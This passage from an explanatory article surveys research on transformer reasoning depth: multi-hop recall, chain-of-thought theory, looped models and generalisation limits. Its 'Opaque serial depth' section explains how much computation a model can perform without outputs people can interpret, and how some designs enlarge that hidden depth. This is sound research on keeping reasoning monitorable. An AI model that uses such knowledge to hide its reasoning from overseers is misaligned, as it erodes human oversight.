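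These word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but the model relies on them heavily to answer two-hop questions. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every position across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 got almost no two-hop questions right. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging the mood of a text hardly changed. Its scores on grade-school maths fell much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its reasoning.

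In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the network. The model then named Victor Hugo rather than Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Most of the network's processing therefore seems to work without these directions, as the pattern-matching view would predict, while a small shared store passes intermediate results from one step to the next. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the difference between keeping one's balance, which happens unnoticed, and planning where to go shopping.

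The method finds only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, so it probably misses part of the store. That may be one reason 30 to 46% of the exchanges failed. Another is that the model may have answered some of these questions without using the bridge.

### When the bridge comes too late

Models often fail two-hop questions even though they can answer both parts separately. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A typical question was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers excluded questions that a model could answer from a fragment, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

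To locate the bridge, the researchers copied the activity from one position into a different prompt that asks the model to describe what that activity represents. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the model could first identify John Lennon from the activity at "Imagine" at about layer 8 on average, and Yoko Ono from the activity at the last position at about layer 17. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at about layer 9 for questions the model got right and layer 12 for those it got wrong.

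Biran and colleagues suspected that when the model works out the bridge late, the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they took the activity from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and ran the layers in between again, which in effect gave the model more layers without further training. This corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

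The experiment probably exaggerates how many failures happen because a step comes too late, since it counted a question as corrected if any combination of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such combinations, and some of them might work by luck. The experiment does show that the model often had the facts it needed but did not combine them in its normal forward pass.

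*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers. Biran's measurements give some reason for doubt. In three of the six models, the answer appeared earlier on average than the bridge at the last position of the prompt. In Llama 3 70B, the answer appeared there at about layer 31 and the bridge at about layer 35. But the bridge had already appeared at "Imagine" by layer 27, so the result is compatible with a model that finds the bridge at "Imagine" and passes only the necessary information to the last position. The averages also come from different sets of questions.

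### Storing every fact twice

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) explain in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* why the second fact may be missing from the later layers. They trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 people and things, with 20 facts about each. The model saw all 40,000 facts individually and many two-hop combinations of 95% of them. The researchers held back other combinations for testing.

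By the time the model fitted its training data, after about 14,000 steps, its accuracy on new combinations had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. For the remaining 5% of facts, which never appeared in a combination during training, two-hop accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

After the long training, the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second, so the model had to store facts in both places. This still takes much less storage than memorising the combinations. With about 7 combinations for each of the 38,000 facts, memorising means storing around 312,000 items, while the two-stage method needs at most 76,000. Weight decay favours the method that stores less, as it does when small networks grok modular addition. When the training data had 18 combinations per fact, the model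 learned the two-stage method almost as quickly as it fitted the data.

Wang and colleagues think the model failed completely on the remaining 5% because training never used those facts as a second hop, so nothing led the model to store them in its upper layers. A transformer's layers have separate weights, so layer 6 can't look up a fact stored in layer 2. On another task, comparing a property of two people or things, the model did generalise to facts it had seen only individually, because it can look up both facts in the same layers at the same time. The researchers suggest letting layers share their memory, for instance by running the same layers repeatedly.

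This may also be why Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, found strong evidence in real language models for the first hop but much less for the second. Longer chains are harder to learn. In 2025 Yuekun Yao and colleagues trained small transformers on chains of two, three and four hops and found that the layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data required grew exponentially.

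### A shortcut that subtraction breaks

Facts about people may occur together in the training text, so arithmetic is a cleaner test. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on short chains of additions and subtractions, such as

$$a = 3 + 4, \quad b = a - 2, \quad c = b + 6$$

with the question "What is $c$?" All sums were modulo 23, and the model had to give the answer immediately. After training on chains of up to five steps, it got all new chains of that length right, as well as 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven.

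The model worked through these chains in order, computing each variable at the end of the step that defines it and using the result in higher layers at the next step. When the researchers limited each position's attention to its own step, accuracy collapsed. It recovered quickly when they also allowed attention to the previous step.

But this happened only when the steps always came in the right order. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order in training, accuracy fell as the chains got longer. The model had learned to collect the numbers and add them up, which requires no intermediate results. In the example, $3 + 4 - 2 + 6 = 11$, and the terms can be added in any order. If the second step is $b = 2 - a$, the minus sign applies to everything computed before it, and the right answer is $-3 - 4 + 2 + 6 = 1$. The model did badly on chains like this one, which subtract an earlier result.

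Lin and colleagues report that leading language models have the same weakness and conclude that these models also rely on shortcuts when they don't write out their reasoning. But their evidence is that the large models make a similar pattern of mistakes, which could have a different cause. The first experiment in the paper also contradicts the broad claim in the title, since a transformer learned to compute in steps and applied the method to longer chains than it had been trained on.

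Lack of depth doesn't explain the failure either. Each step either adds a number to the previous result or subtracts the previous result from a number, and two such steps in a row equal one step of the same kind. Seven steps can therefore be combined in pairs in three rounds, much like cup shuffles. Because the steps are in shuffled order, the model must also match up the variables, but doubling helps with that as well. Twelve layers are probably enough to carry out a correct method, but training did not find one.

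### Answering without writing anything first

Until recently, most language models were poor at multi-hop questions unless they could write out the steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested newer models on questions that combine unrelated facts. To answer one of them, a model has to add the atomic number of lanthanum to 1900, recall who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year, and give the day of the month on which the winner was born. The atomic number is 57, Albert Camus won in 1957, and he was born on the 7th of November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got this right without writing anything before the answer.

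| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, so GPT-4's three-hop result is no better than guessing. Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5, so progress isn't perfectly steady. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops.

Opus 4.5 had the knowledge to answer the questions, since it got 99.7% of the individual hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users can't switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer for the model and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, but still puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the score at a little under 10%.

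Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also had the help of filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed between the question and the answer. Without it, Gemini's accuracy fell to 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4's fell to 17% and 5%. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no more layers to compute through in sequence. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler did not improve the scores of two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on common tests.

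If each additional hop succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini would get $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the three-hop questions right, close to the 34% it achieved. At the same rate, it would get $0.6^3$, or about 22%, of the four-hop questions right, but it scored near chance. We would expect such a sharp drop if the model runs out of layers, although the four-hop questions also combine different kinds of facts.

Accuracy drops sharply when questions about similar facts require one more dependent step. In 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died without writing anything first. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro now correctly answer 168 every time. A model can recall both numbers in parallel and then add them. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right on a set of such sums, but only 7.3% on a similar set that added one more lookup by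 asking for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Gemini fell from 89% to 36%.

These failures also depend on where the facts come from, so depth alone can't explain them. Greenblatt put tables of all the possible facts into the prompt, so that the model only had to match entries. With the tables and the question repeated, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Repetition adds no layers, so the model has enough depth for these chains, at least if it can combine table entries in parallel. The model does worse when it has to recall the facts from its weights, as one would expect if many of them are stored only in the lower layers.

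The same researcher had tested competition mathematics in December 2025. Opus 4.5, when it had to answer immediately, solved about half of the problems that would take a typical participant in a leading American school contest three and a half minutes. The human time for problems that models could solve about half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times itself, so the trend is more reliable than the number of minutes. The time a person needs is also a poor guide to how many dependent steps the network takes.

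### Did the models memorise the combinations?

Some answers that appear to take two steps come directly from memory. If a training text about a John Lennon song mentions Yoko Ono, the model can link the song to her without first identifying Lennon. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by removing questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. When the best models knew both facts, they still combined them about 80% of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time if it was a year.

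A purely mechanical ability to chain facts should not depend so much on the type of bridge. Wang's experiment suggests that the difference comes from the training text. People often write about countries indirectly, as in "the capital of the country where she was born", but seldom write about years this way. Training on these indirect references may lead a model to store facts about countries in its later layers. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) states a related conclusion in its title.

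Experiments with invented facts rule out memorised combinations. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people. The models could combine two facts without writing out the steps if both had appeared together in training or were in the prompt, but failed when they had learned the facts in separate documents. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) describes the same difficulty for facts that occur in different paragraphs. However, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a revised version of the 2024 paper, Balesni and colleagues report that models can combine an invented fact with one they already knew from ordinary training. This is real two-hop recall, because no text could have contained that combination.

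Memorised combinations are also an unlikely explanation for Greenblatt's results, because few people can have written about combinations such as the Nobel laureate whose year matches the atomic number of lanthanum. Familiarity with the individual facts did help Opus 4, whose two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% on a set of better-known facts, although Gemini's score fell slightly. Exposure in training therefore seems to affect which facts a model can combine, even when the combination was not in its training data.

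Anthropic's 2026 experiments are consistent with this. In prompts about France's capital, language, continent and so on, the researchers replaced the model's internal direction for "France" with the direction for another country. They did the same for months, animals and numbers. They used the same replacement direction for different questions, and the answer changed to match it in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 with a stronger replacement. Countries worked best and numbers worst. One replacement would not work across different questions if the model had memorised a separate answer for each combination, but the method is far from uniform across kinds of knowledge.

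### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Chess programs traditionally choose a move by searching through possible continuations. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of one such program, Stockfish, using about 15 billion examples from 10 million games. The transformer estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the best move without searching through continuations. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

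Both sides of the debate cite this result. Some say it shows how far pattern recognition can go in a task that seems to require long calculation. Others reply that "without search" describes only the program around the network, and that the network may have learned to look ahead within a forward pass. The rating doesn't show which side is right. It was much lower against other chess programs, about 2300, and Stockfish remained stronger.

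In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues also looked for such look-ahead in the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines the network with search. They studied the network without search. It is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares like a token. They used puzzles that a weaker network failed, in which the best line consists of a move, the opponent's reply and a second move by the player.

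The researchers replaced the activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the player's own second move would end had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice of first move. One attention head carried information from that square back to the square of the first move, and cutting this link did much more damage than cutting the head's other links. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

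The probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network could recognise a familiar combination and represent all its moves without calculating anything. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the later move helps determine the earlier one. But the puzzles have forced lines, which are the easiest to foresee, and following one line is much simpler than comparing many. In 2025 Diogo Cruz extended the work and reported that the network uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how far it looks varies a lot with the position. These results for Leela don't establish that Ruoss's network does the same, but they mean we can't assume that a network without a search program chooses moves by surface patterns alone.

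Clearer evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without any built-in method of planning. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the player would later step onto it and which way the player would later push a box off it. The probes recovered whole routes before the player had taken them.

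When the researchers altered the network's activity to represent a different route, the player usually followed it. The plans grew in parallel, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network abandoned routes that didn't work. The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation before moving.

This network is recurrent, however. It runs its three layers three times for every move and carries its state over to the next move, so it doesn't have to finish a plan in one pass. In 2024 Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar network sometimes walks in circles in difficult levels, which gives it more steps to compute before it has to push a box. When they let the network run for a few extra steps before its first move, much of the circling disappeared.

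## Does writing out intermediate steps remove the limit?

The Sokoban network gained time to plan by walking in circles. A language model can similarly gain time by writing intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought, because every token it writes gives it another forward pass.

### From the top layer back to the bottom

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*. A written token goes back to the bottom. The top layer produces it and the first layer of the next pass reads it, so whatever the model worked out in choosing that token can now influence every layer again. A model with 100 layers can take at most 100 layer-steps in a row in a single pass. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the chain can be up to

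$$100 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

layer-steps long. This is a maximum, since a token that hardly depends on the previous ones adds little to the chain.

Tracking the five cups becomes easy when the model writes down the arrangement after every shuffle, because each pass then only has to apply one shuffle to the arrangement already written.

### How much the steps add

Several groups have proved how much a transformer gains from writing. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school exercises, working out an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations, both in modular arithmetic. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can give the answer directly for problems of every size. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can do the arithmetic if it writes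 lines like these:

$$(2+3)\times(7-4) \;\to\; 5\times(7-4) \;\to\; 5\times 3 \;\to\; 15$$

Each line carries out one operation and copies the rest. A four-layer transformer is enough for the equations. The researchers' transformers mostly got less than 60% right when they had to answer directly, but learned to produce whole solutions when they could write out the steps.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can imitate any Boolean circuit with $T$ gates, however deep the circuit is. At each step, attention fetches the values of the next gate's two inputs, the feed-forward block computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. The 32-bit adder with 288 NAND gates would take 288 written bits.

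A very short chain adds almost no computational power. Ten written bits have only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible values, so a wide circuit could check them all in parallel and select the one in which every bit follows from the bits before it. In general, a chain of about $\log n$ tokens has only polynomially many possible values, and a circuit can check them all in constant depth.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of intermediate steps affects what a transformer can compute. The table combines their results with the earlier ones, for an input of $n$ tokens and a fixed number of layers.

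| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most problems that need very little working memory |
| About $n$ | Any automaton, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

The last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps.

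In theory, then, writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on depth. But these proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual kind of normalisation. A polynomial number of steps can also be far too many in practice. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, $n^2$ steps means writing a hundred million tokens.

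### Is it the depth or the extra information?

Written steps might instead help simply because a model trained on worked solutions gets more information about each problem than one trained on answers alone. Li and colleagues tested this by giving some models the intermediate results only as training targets. At each shuffle of five objects, these models had to predict the arrangement so far, but they couldn't read back their earlier predictions. They did badly, while models that could read the steps back solved the task even with few layers. Models trained only on final answers stayed at about 20% accuracy most of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

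He and colleagues measured how many shuffles a transformer can follow in a single pass. They used the 60 arrangements of five objects that even shuffles can produce, and trained small transformers to give the running answer at every position. Without written steps, models with two layers could follow about 8 shuffles, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Going from four layers to eight therefore nearly quadrupled the length, which is more than the doubling expected if each layer added a fixed number of shuffles, but less than the 16-fold increase expected if each layer doubled the length.

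Models that wrote out every arrangement answered correctly at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

Some of the other results in the same paper probably have little to do with depth. Models that wrote down only every second arrangement, or fewer, never did better than chance. But writing every second arrangement only requires following two shuffles at a time, and four layers can follow about 30. The models more likely failed because nothing in training showed them how to do the skipped steps, which is also what makes hidden parity hard to learn. Without written steps, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3%, even on four shuffles, which a two-layer network can learn. They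 did equally badly on a version that only requires counting.

He and colleagues let open reasoning models write out their working on competition mathematics problems, then replaced the working with filler and made the models answer at once. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the working changed accuracy by less than five points, because a model can still find the sentence that states the answer. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its working on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest, it got 33% right. That half already contained the answer for 38% of the problems. The model therefore finds the answer while it writes, and the last pass mostly copies it. This doesn't prove that the problems require a long chain of dependent steps, because nobody knows how well the best possible shallow circuit would do on them.

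### Opaque serial depth

Unlike a chain of thought, the activity inside a network is hard for people to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without an intermediate result that people can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, every written token is such a result, so the opaque depth is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes.

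Other designs can have much more. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width of the vectors, $T$ the number of tokens and $C$ the number of reasoning steps that the model passes on as vectors. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L\,(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network that passes a state from token to token | $(L+T)\log D$ |
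| Transformer that feeds back vectors instead of tokens | $L\,C\,(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model that keeps unreadable memories between uses | no limit |

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\big)$$

GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, which gives $96 \times 84 = 8{,}064$ steps, almost the same as the rough count by supporters of the lookup-table model. With a thousand passes, each feeding vectors instead of words into the next, the total would be about eight million steps.

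Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that opaque serial depth closely follows the number of layers in most open models and has grown slowly. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, which is about twice that of GPT-3, from 2020. Much deeper forward passes therefore can't explain how much better open models have become at reasoning since then. The depth of the leading companies' closed models is not public, but Redwood Research would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep as the deepest of these open models.

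The measure depends on a judgement about what people can interpret. Redwood Research counts a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from ordinary text or similar material, even if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. The step count can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high for its number of layers because some of its calculations are long but take very little compute, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in the definition.

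### Running the same layers again

A model can also get more depth without writing anything if it runs the same layers several times before choosing a token. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared such looped models with ordinary ones. A one-layer transformer could not learn to add 32 three-digit numbers. The same layer run 12 times got 99.6% of the sums right, almost as many as a model with 12 separate layers and 12 times as many weights.

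They also trained language models on ordinary text, with about a billion parameters in the largest.

| Model | Recalling facts | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Simple variable puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, run twice | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |

In the variable puzzles, the model reads assignments such as $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $c = a$ and must give the value of $c$. Running the layers twice made up for all of the missing weights on these puzzles, but only about a third of them on facts. This makes sense if following assignments depends on the number of steps more than on storage, which facts need. The result for word problems is less certain, because a variant that repeated only the middle layers scored 28.3%.

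Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped model can imitate $T$ written steps with $T$ loops. But if the number of loops is fixed in advance, so is the depth, and the model is still confined to TC0. In their experiments, accuracy grew with the logarithm of the depth, so each doubling of the number of loops raised accuracy by the same amount.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a larger model of this kind, with 3.5 billion parameters (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). It has two layers that read the input, four that it repeats and two that produce the output, so 32 repetitions give $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. The number of repetitions varied at random during training so that users could later choose how many to run. The model's results on an elementary science quiz stopped improving after a few repetitions, but its results on grade-school maths kept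 improving for longer. Ordinary language models show little sign of using more layers for harder problems.

Later looped models do better for their size. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) presents two models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which run their layers four times. They match ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. Controlled experiments suggest they are better at using knowledge than ordinary models but don't store more of it.

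In 2026 researchers were working on making loops more efficient and easier to add. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop makes the user wait longer and, in standard software, takes up more memory. Its subtitle recommends looping only once. *Learning from Recurrence* (November 2026) describes how to convert a finished ordinary model into a looped one by training it further, with an average of 4, 8 or 32 repetitions. It is not publicly known whether the strongest closed models use loops.

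### Is one token too narrow a channel?

Geiping and colleagues think it is wasteful to reduce all of a model's internal reasoning to one token at a time. Their model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits. The vector used to predict each token has 5,280 numbers of 16 bits each, or 84,480 bits in total, although the model can't use all of them effectively.

Rule 110, the rule for updating a row of black and white cells, shows how much computation writing out intermediate steps can take. A network of GPT-3's size could in principle work out a cell's colour 672 ticks ahead in one pass. To look much further ahead in a row of 1,000 cells, the model has to write out the whole row at tick 672 before it can continue. If each token records the colour of one cell, this takes 1,000 tokens and up to 96,000 layer-steps. With a separate token for every pattern of fifteen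 cells, which GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 is just large enough to hold, the model would need only 67 tokens.

The channel is less narrow than this suggests, because higher layers in a new pass can still use the activity stored at earlier positions. Only results that the lower layers have to use again must go through the written text. The theorems also show that writing one token at a time is enough to solve every problem in P, although the narrow channel makes the model write more.

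One alternative is to feed the final vector straight back into the first layer, as Shibo Hao and colleagues did in 2024 in a system called COCONUT. Geiping and colleagues hope that reasoning in vectors will let a model explore several directions at once, whereas a written sentence commits it to one. But words may also have an advantage, because choosing one token out of thousands removes small errors that might otherwise build up from pass to pass, as they do between superposed circuits.

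### Lunt's argument about new insights

Some critics accept that a model can reason through many written steps but doubt that it will think of anything new. Taylor Lunt made this argument in a 2025 blog post, *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*. Most problems worth solving, such as curing cancer or designing better chips, have far too many possible solutions to check one by one. People can still solve them because earlier discoveries let them ignore nearly all of the possibilities. Someone who knows basic chess strategy, for example, never considers most of the roughly $10^{120}$ possible games. In Lunt's terms, shallow thinking is using such discoveries, and deep thinking is making them.

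Lunt's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. It discovered its own strategies during training, which took a great deal of computation. By his estimate, playing one game afterwards takes 10 to 100 billion times less, because the program only applies what it has learned. He argues that a language model likewise answers questions by applying insights that people have already written down, and that step-by-step reasoning only lets it apply more of them. He thinks a machine that could make discoveries while running would need a new architecture and, as a very rough guess, a million times more computation than GPT-4.5. He did not expect such a machine within ten years.

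Lunt concedes, however, that a model with a chain of thought could in theory learn chess from scratch by writing out games against itself and noting what it learned from each. He agrees that a model could in theory solve any problem this way, so his objection is mainly that doing so would take an absurd amount of computation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had already argued in reply to Lunt's earlier post, *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, that models can use a chain of thought to make intellectual progress they can't make in a single pass. He considered this "probably sufficient" if models get enough training in using it. If it wasn't, he expected companies to notice the bottleneck and invest in recurrent models, all within about a decade. Lunt answered that any architecture would work at a large enough scale, but that the current one requires too much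 scale.

The two sides had little evidence to settle this with. Lunt admitted that when a language model solves a hard problem, an observer can't easily tell whether it found the key idea itself or its training data included a similar problem. He proposed testing models on randomly generated games, where no existing knowledge would help.

### The proofs of 2026

Unsolved problems in mathematics are another test, because nobody can have written down the solution. One example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a version, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core of the algorithm without human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

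The models probably combined existing ideas, as Lunt could point out, but human mathematicians do this too, and if a new combination of old ideas doesn't count as an insight, few human proofs contain one. These systems produced new insights in any ordinary sense of the word, about nine years before the end of the period in which Lunt thought this would not happen.

The proofs also give no evidence about what a single forward pass can do. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) describes a system that proved another conjecture about quantum computers on the third day of a run, which left time for an enormous number of passes. This fits Kokotajlo's view that many passes can achieve what one can't, though some of these models may also have loops or other sources of hidden depth.

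Other kinds of research give Lunt more support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks the models mostly reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

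A plausible explanation for the difference is that a proof can be checked. A system working on a theorem can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail, and a program such as Lean can verify the final result. No program can check whether a model has chosen the most interesting finding in a report, and a model that overrates its own work is unlikely to try again. Lunt wrote that machines would make discoveries much faster where they can test ideas quickly, as in chess, than in medicine or economics. That part of his argument fits the evidence of 2026 well, and it doesn't depend on how many layers a model has. Too little depth is an unlikely explanation, since the models could write as many steps in these tasks as in a proof.

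## How well do these models generalise to cases unlike their training data?

The models that produced the AI proofs of 2026 can fail at tasks that look much easier, so the proofs don't settle how well models generalise. Which tasks the models fail at is more informative, because the two views of neural networks predict different patterns of failure.

### Rare tasks and difficult tasks

If a model has learned mostly shallow patterns, it should make more errors as a task gets rarer or needs more steps that depend on earlier ones, and how hard people find the task should matter much less. If the model has learned a general procedure, rarity should make little difference. A procedure for adding three-digit numbers should also work for thirty-digit numbers, and a model that can look ahead in chess should still play reasonably well after a rule changes.

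Tom Cunningham, an economist, gives the plainest version of the pattern-matching prediction in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), which is that a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Models have far more training data than any person but generalise from it less well, so they should be comparatively bad at rare tasks. Cunningham's example is "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules that is about as difficult as chess but much rarer. He expects a typical person to be only somewhat better at chess than at chmess, and a typical language model to be far better at chess.

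The theory allows for success on some rare tasks. Hardly anyone has asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but a model can split this request into two common ones. The theory also predicts failure on long tasks, even for a model with unlimited depth. Suppose each part of a task has a 2% chance of being unlike anything in the training data. A task with ten parts then has an 82% chance of containing only familiar parts, and a task with a hundred parts has a 13% chance. When a model fails at a long task, the task may have needed more dependent steps than the model can perform, or it may have contained an unfamiliar part. We can't tell which from the failure alone.

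Cunningham presents no data and doesn't define "sufficiently similar". Without a definition, one can explain any success by pointing to something similar in the training data, and any failure by saying that nothing there was similar enough. The theory is testable only if someone decides in advance what counts as similar.

One way to test generalisation is to change a single rule of a common task. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 problems such as addition in base nine, and chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. GPT-4 did clearly worse than on the ordinary versions but often better than guessing. It was therefore not just looking up familiar cases, which would have done no better than guessing, or using a fully general procedure, which would have worked equally well on both versions.

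### Multiplication from familiar fragments

Long multiplication lets researchers measure precisely how similar a problem is to the training data, because they can list every step. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represented each problem as a network of small operations, such as multiplying two digits or carrying a number. Without special training, ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time.

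The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which included most of the possible problems up to a certain size. It solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every step. They also continued training for 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000, to see whether the model would grok multiplication as small networks grok modular addition. It still failed on the larger problems.

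Some digits of a product can be found without doing the whole calculation. The last digit of 37 × 48 is 6 because 7 × 8 = 56, whatever the other digits are. Dziri and colleagues used statistical relationships like this to predict which digits models would get right even when the rest of the answer was wrong, and the models' answers matched the predictions.

Dziri and colleagues also counted how often the partial calculations needed for each test problem occurred in the training data. These calculations were significantly more common there for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers came after working that contained at least one mistake, so it can't have obtained those answers by following its own working. The researchers conclude that models solve such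 problems by matching fragments of solutions they have seen. However, they had no access to the models' internal activity, so they inferred this from a correlation.

They also offer a theoretical argument that long calculations must go wrong. Suppose each step introduces an error with probability $\varepsilon$, and a later step turns a wrong result back into the right one with probability $c$. After many steps, the chance of having the right result is at most about

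$$\frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $c$ is 0.01%, the limit is only 1%. Dziri and colleagues think $c$ is normally tiny, because a calculation that starts from a wrong number rarely reaches the right answer by luck. But a model that checks its work and fixes mistakes can have a much larger $c$. If $c$ is 9% and $\varepsilon$ is still 1%, the limit rises to 90%. The argument is therefore strong for models that never revisit earlier steps, but much weaker for reasoning models, which often do so in their long chains of thought.

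### Which algorithms carry over to longer inputs

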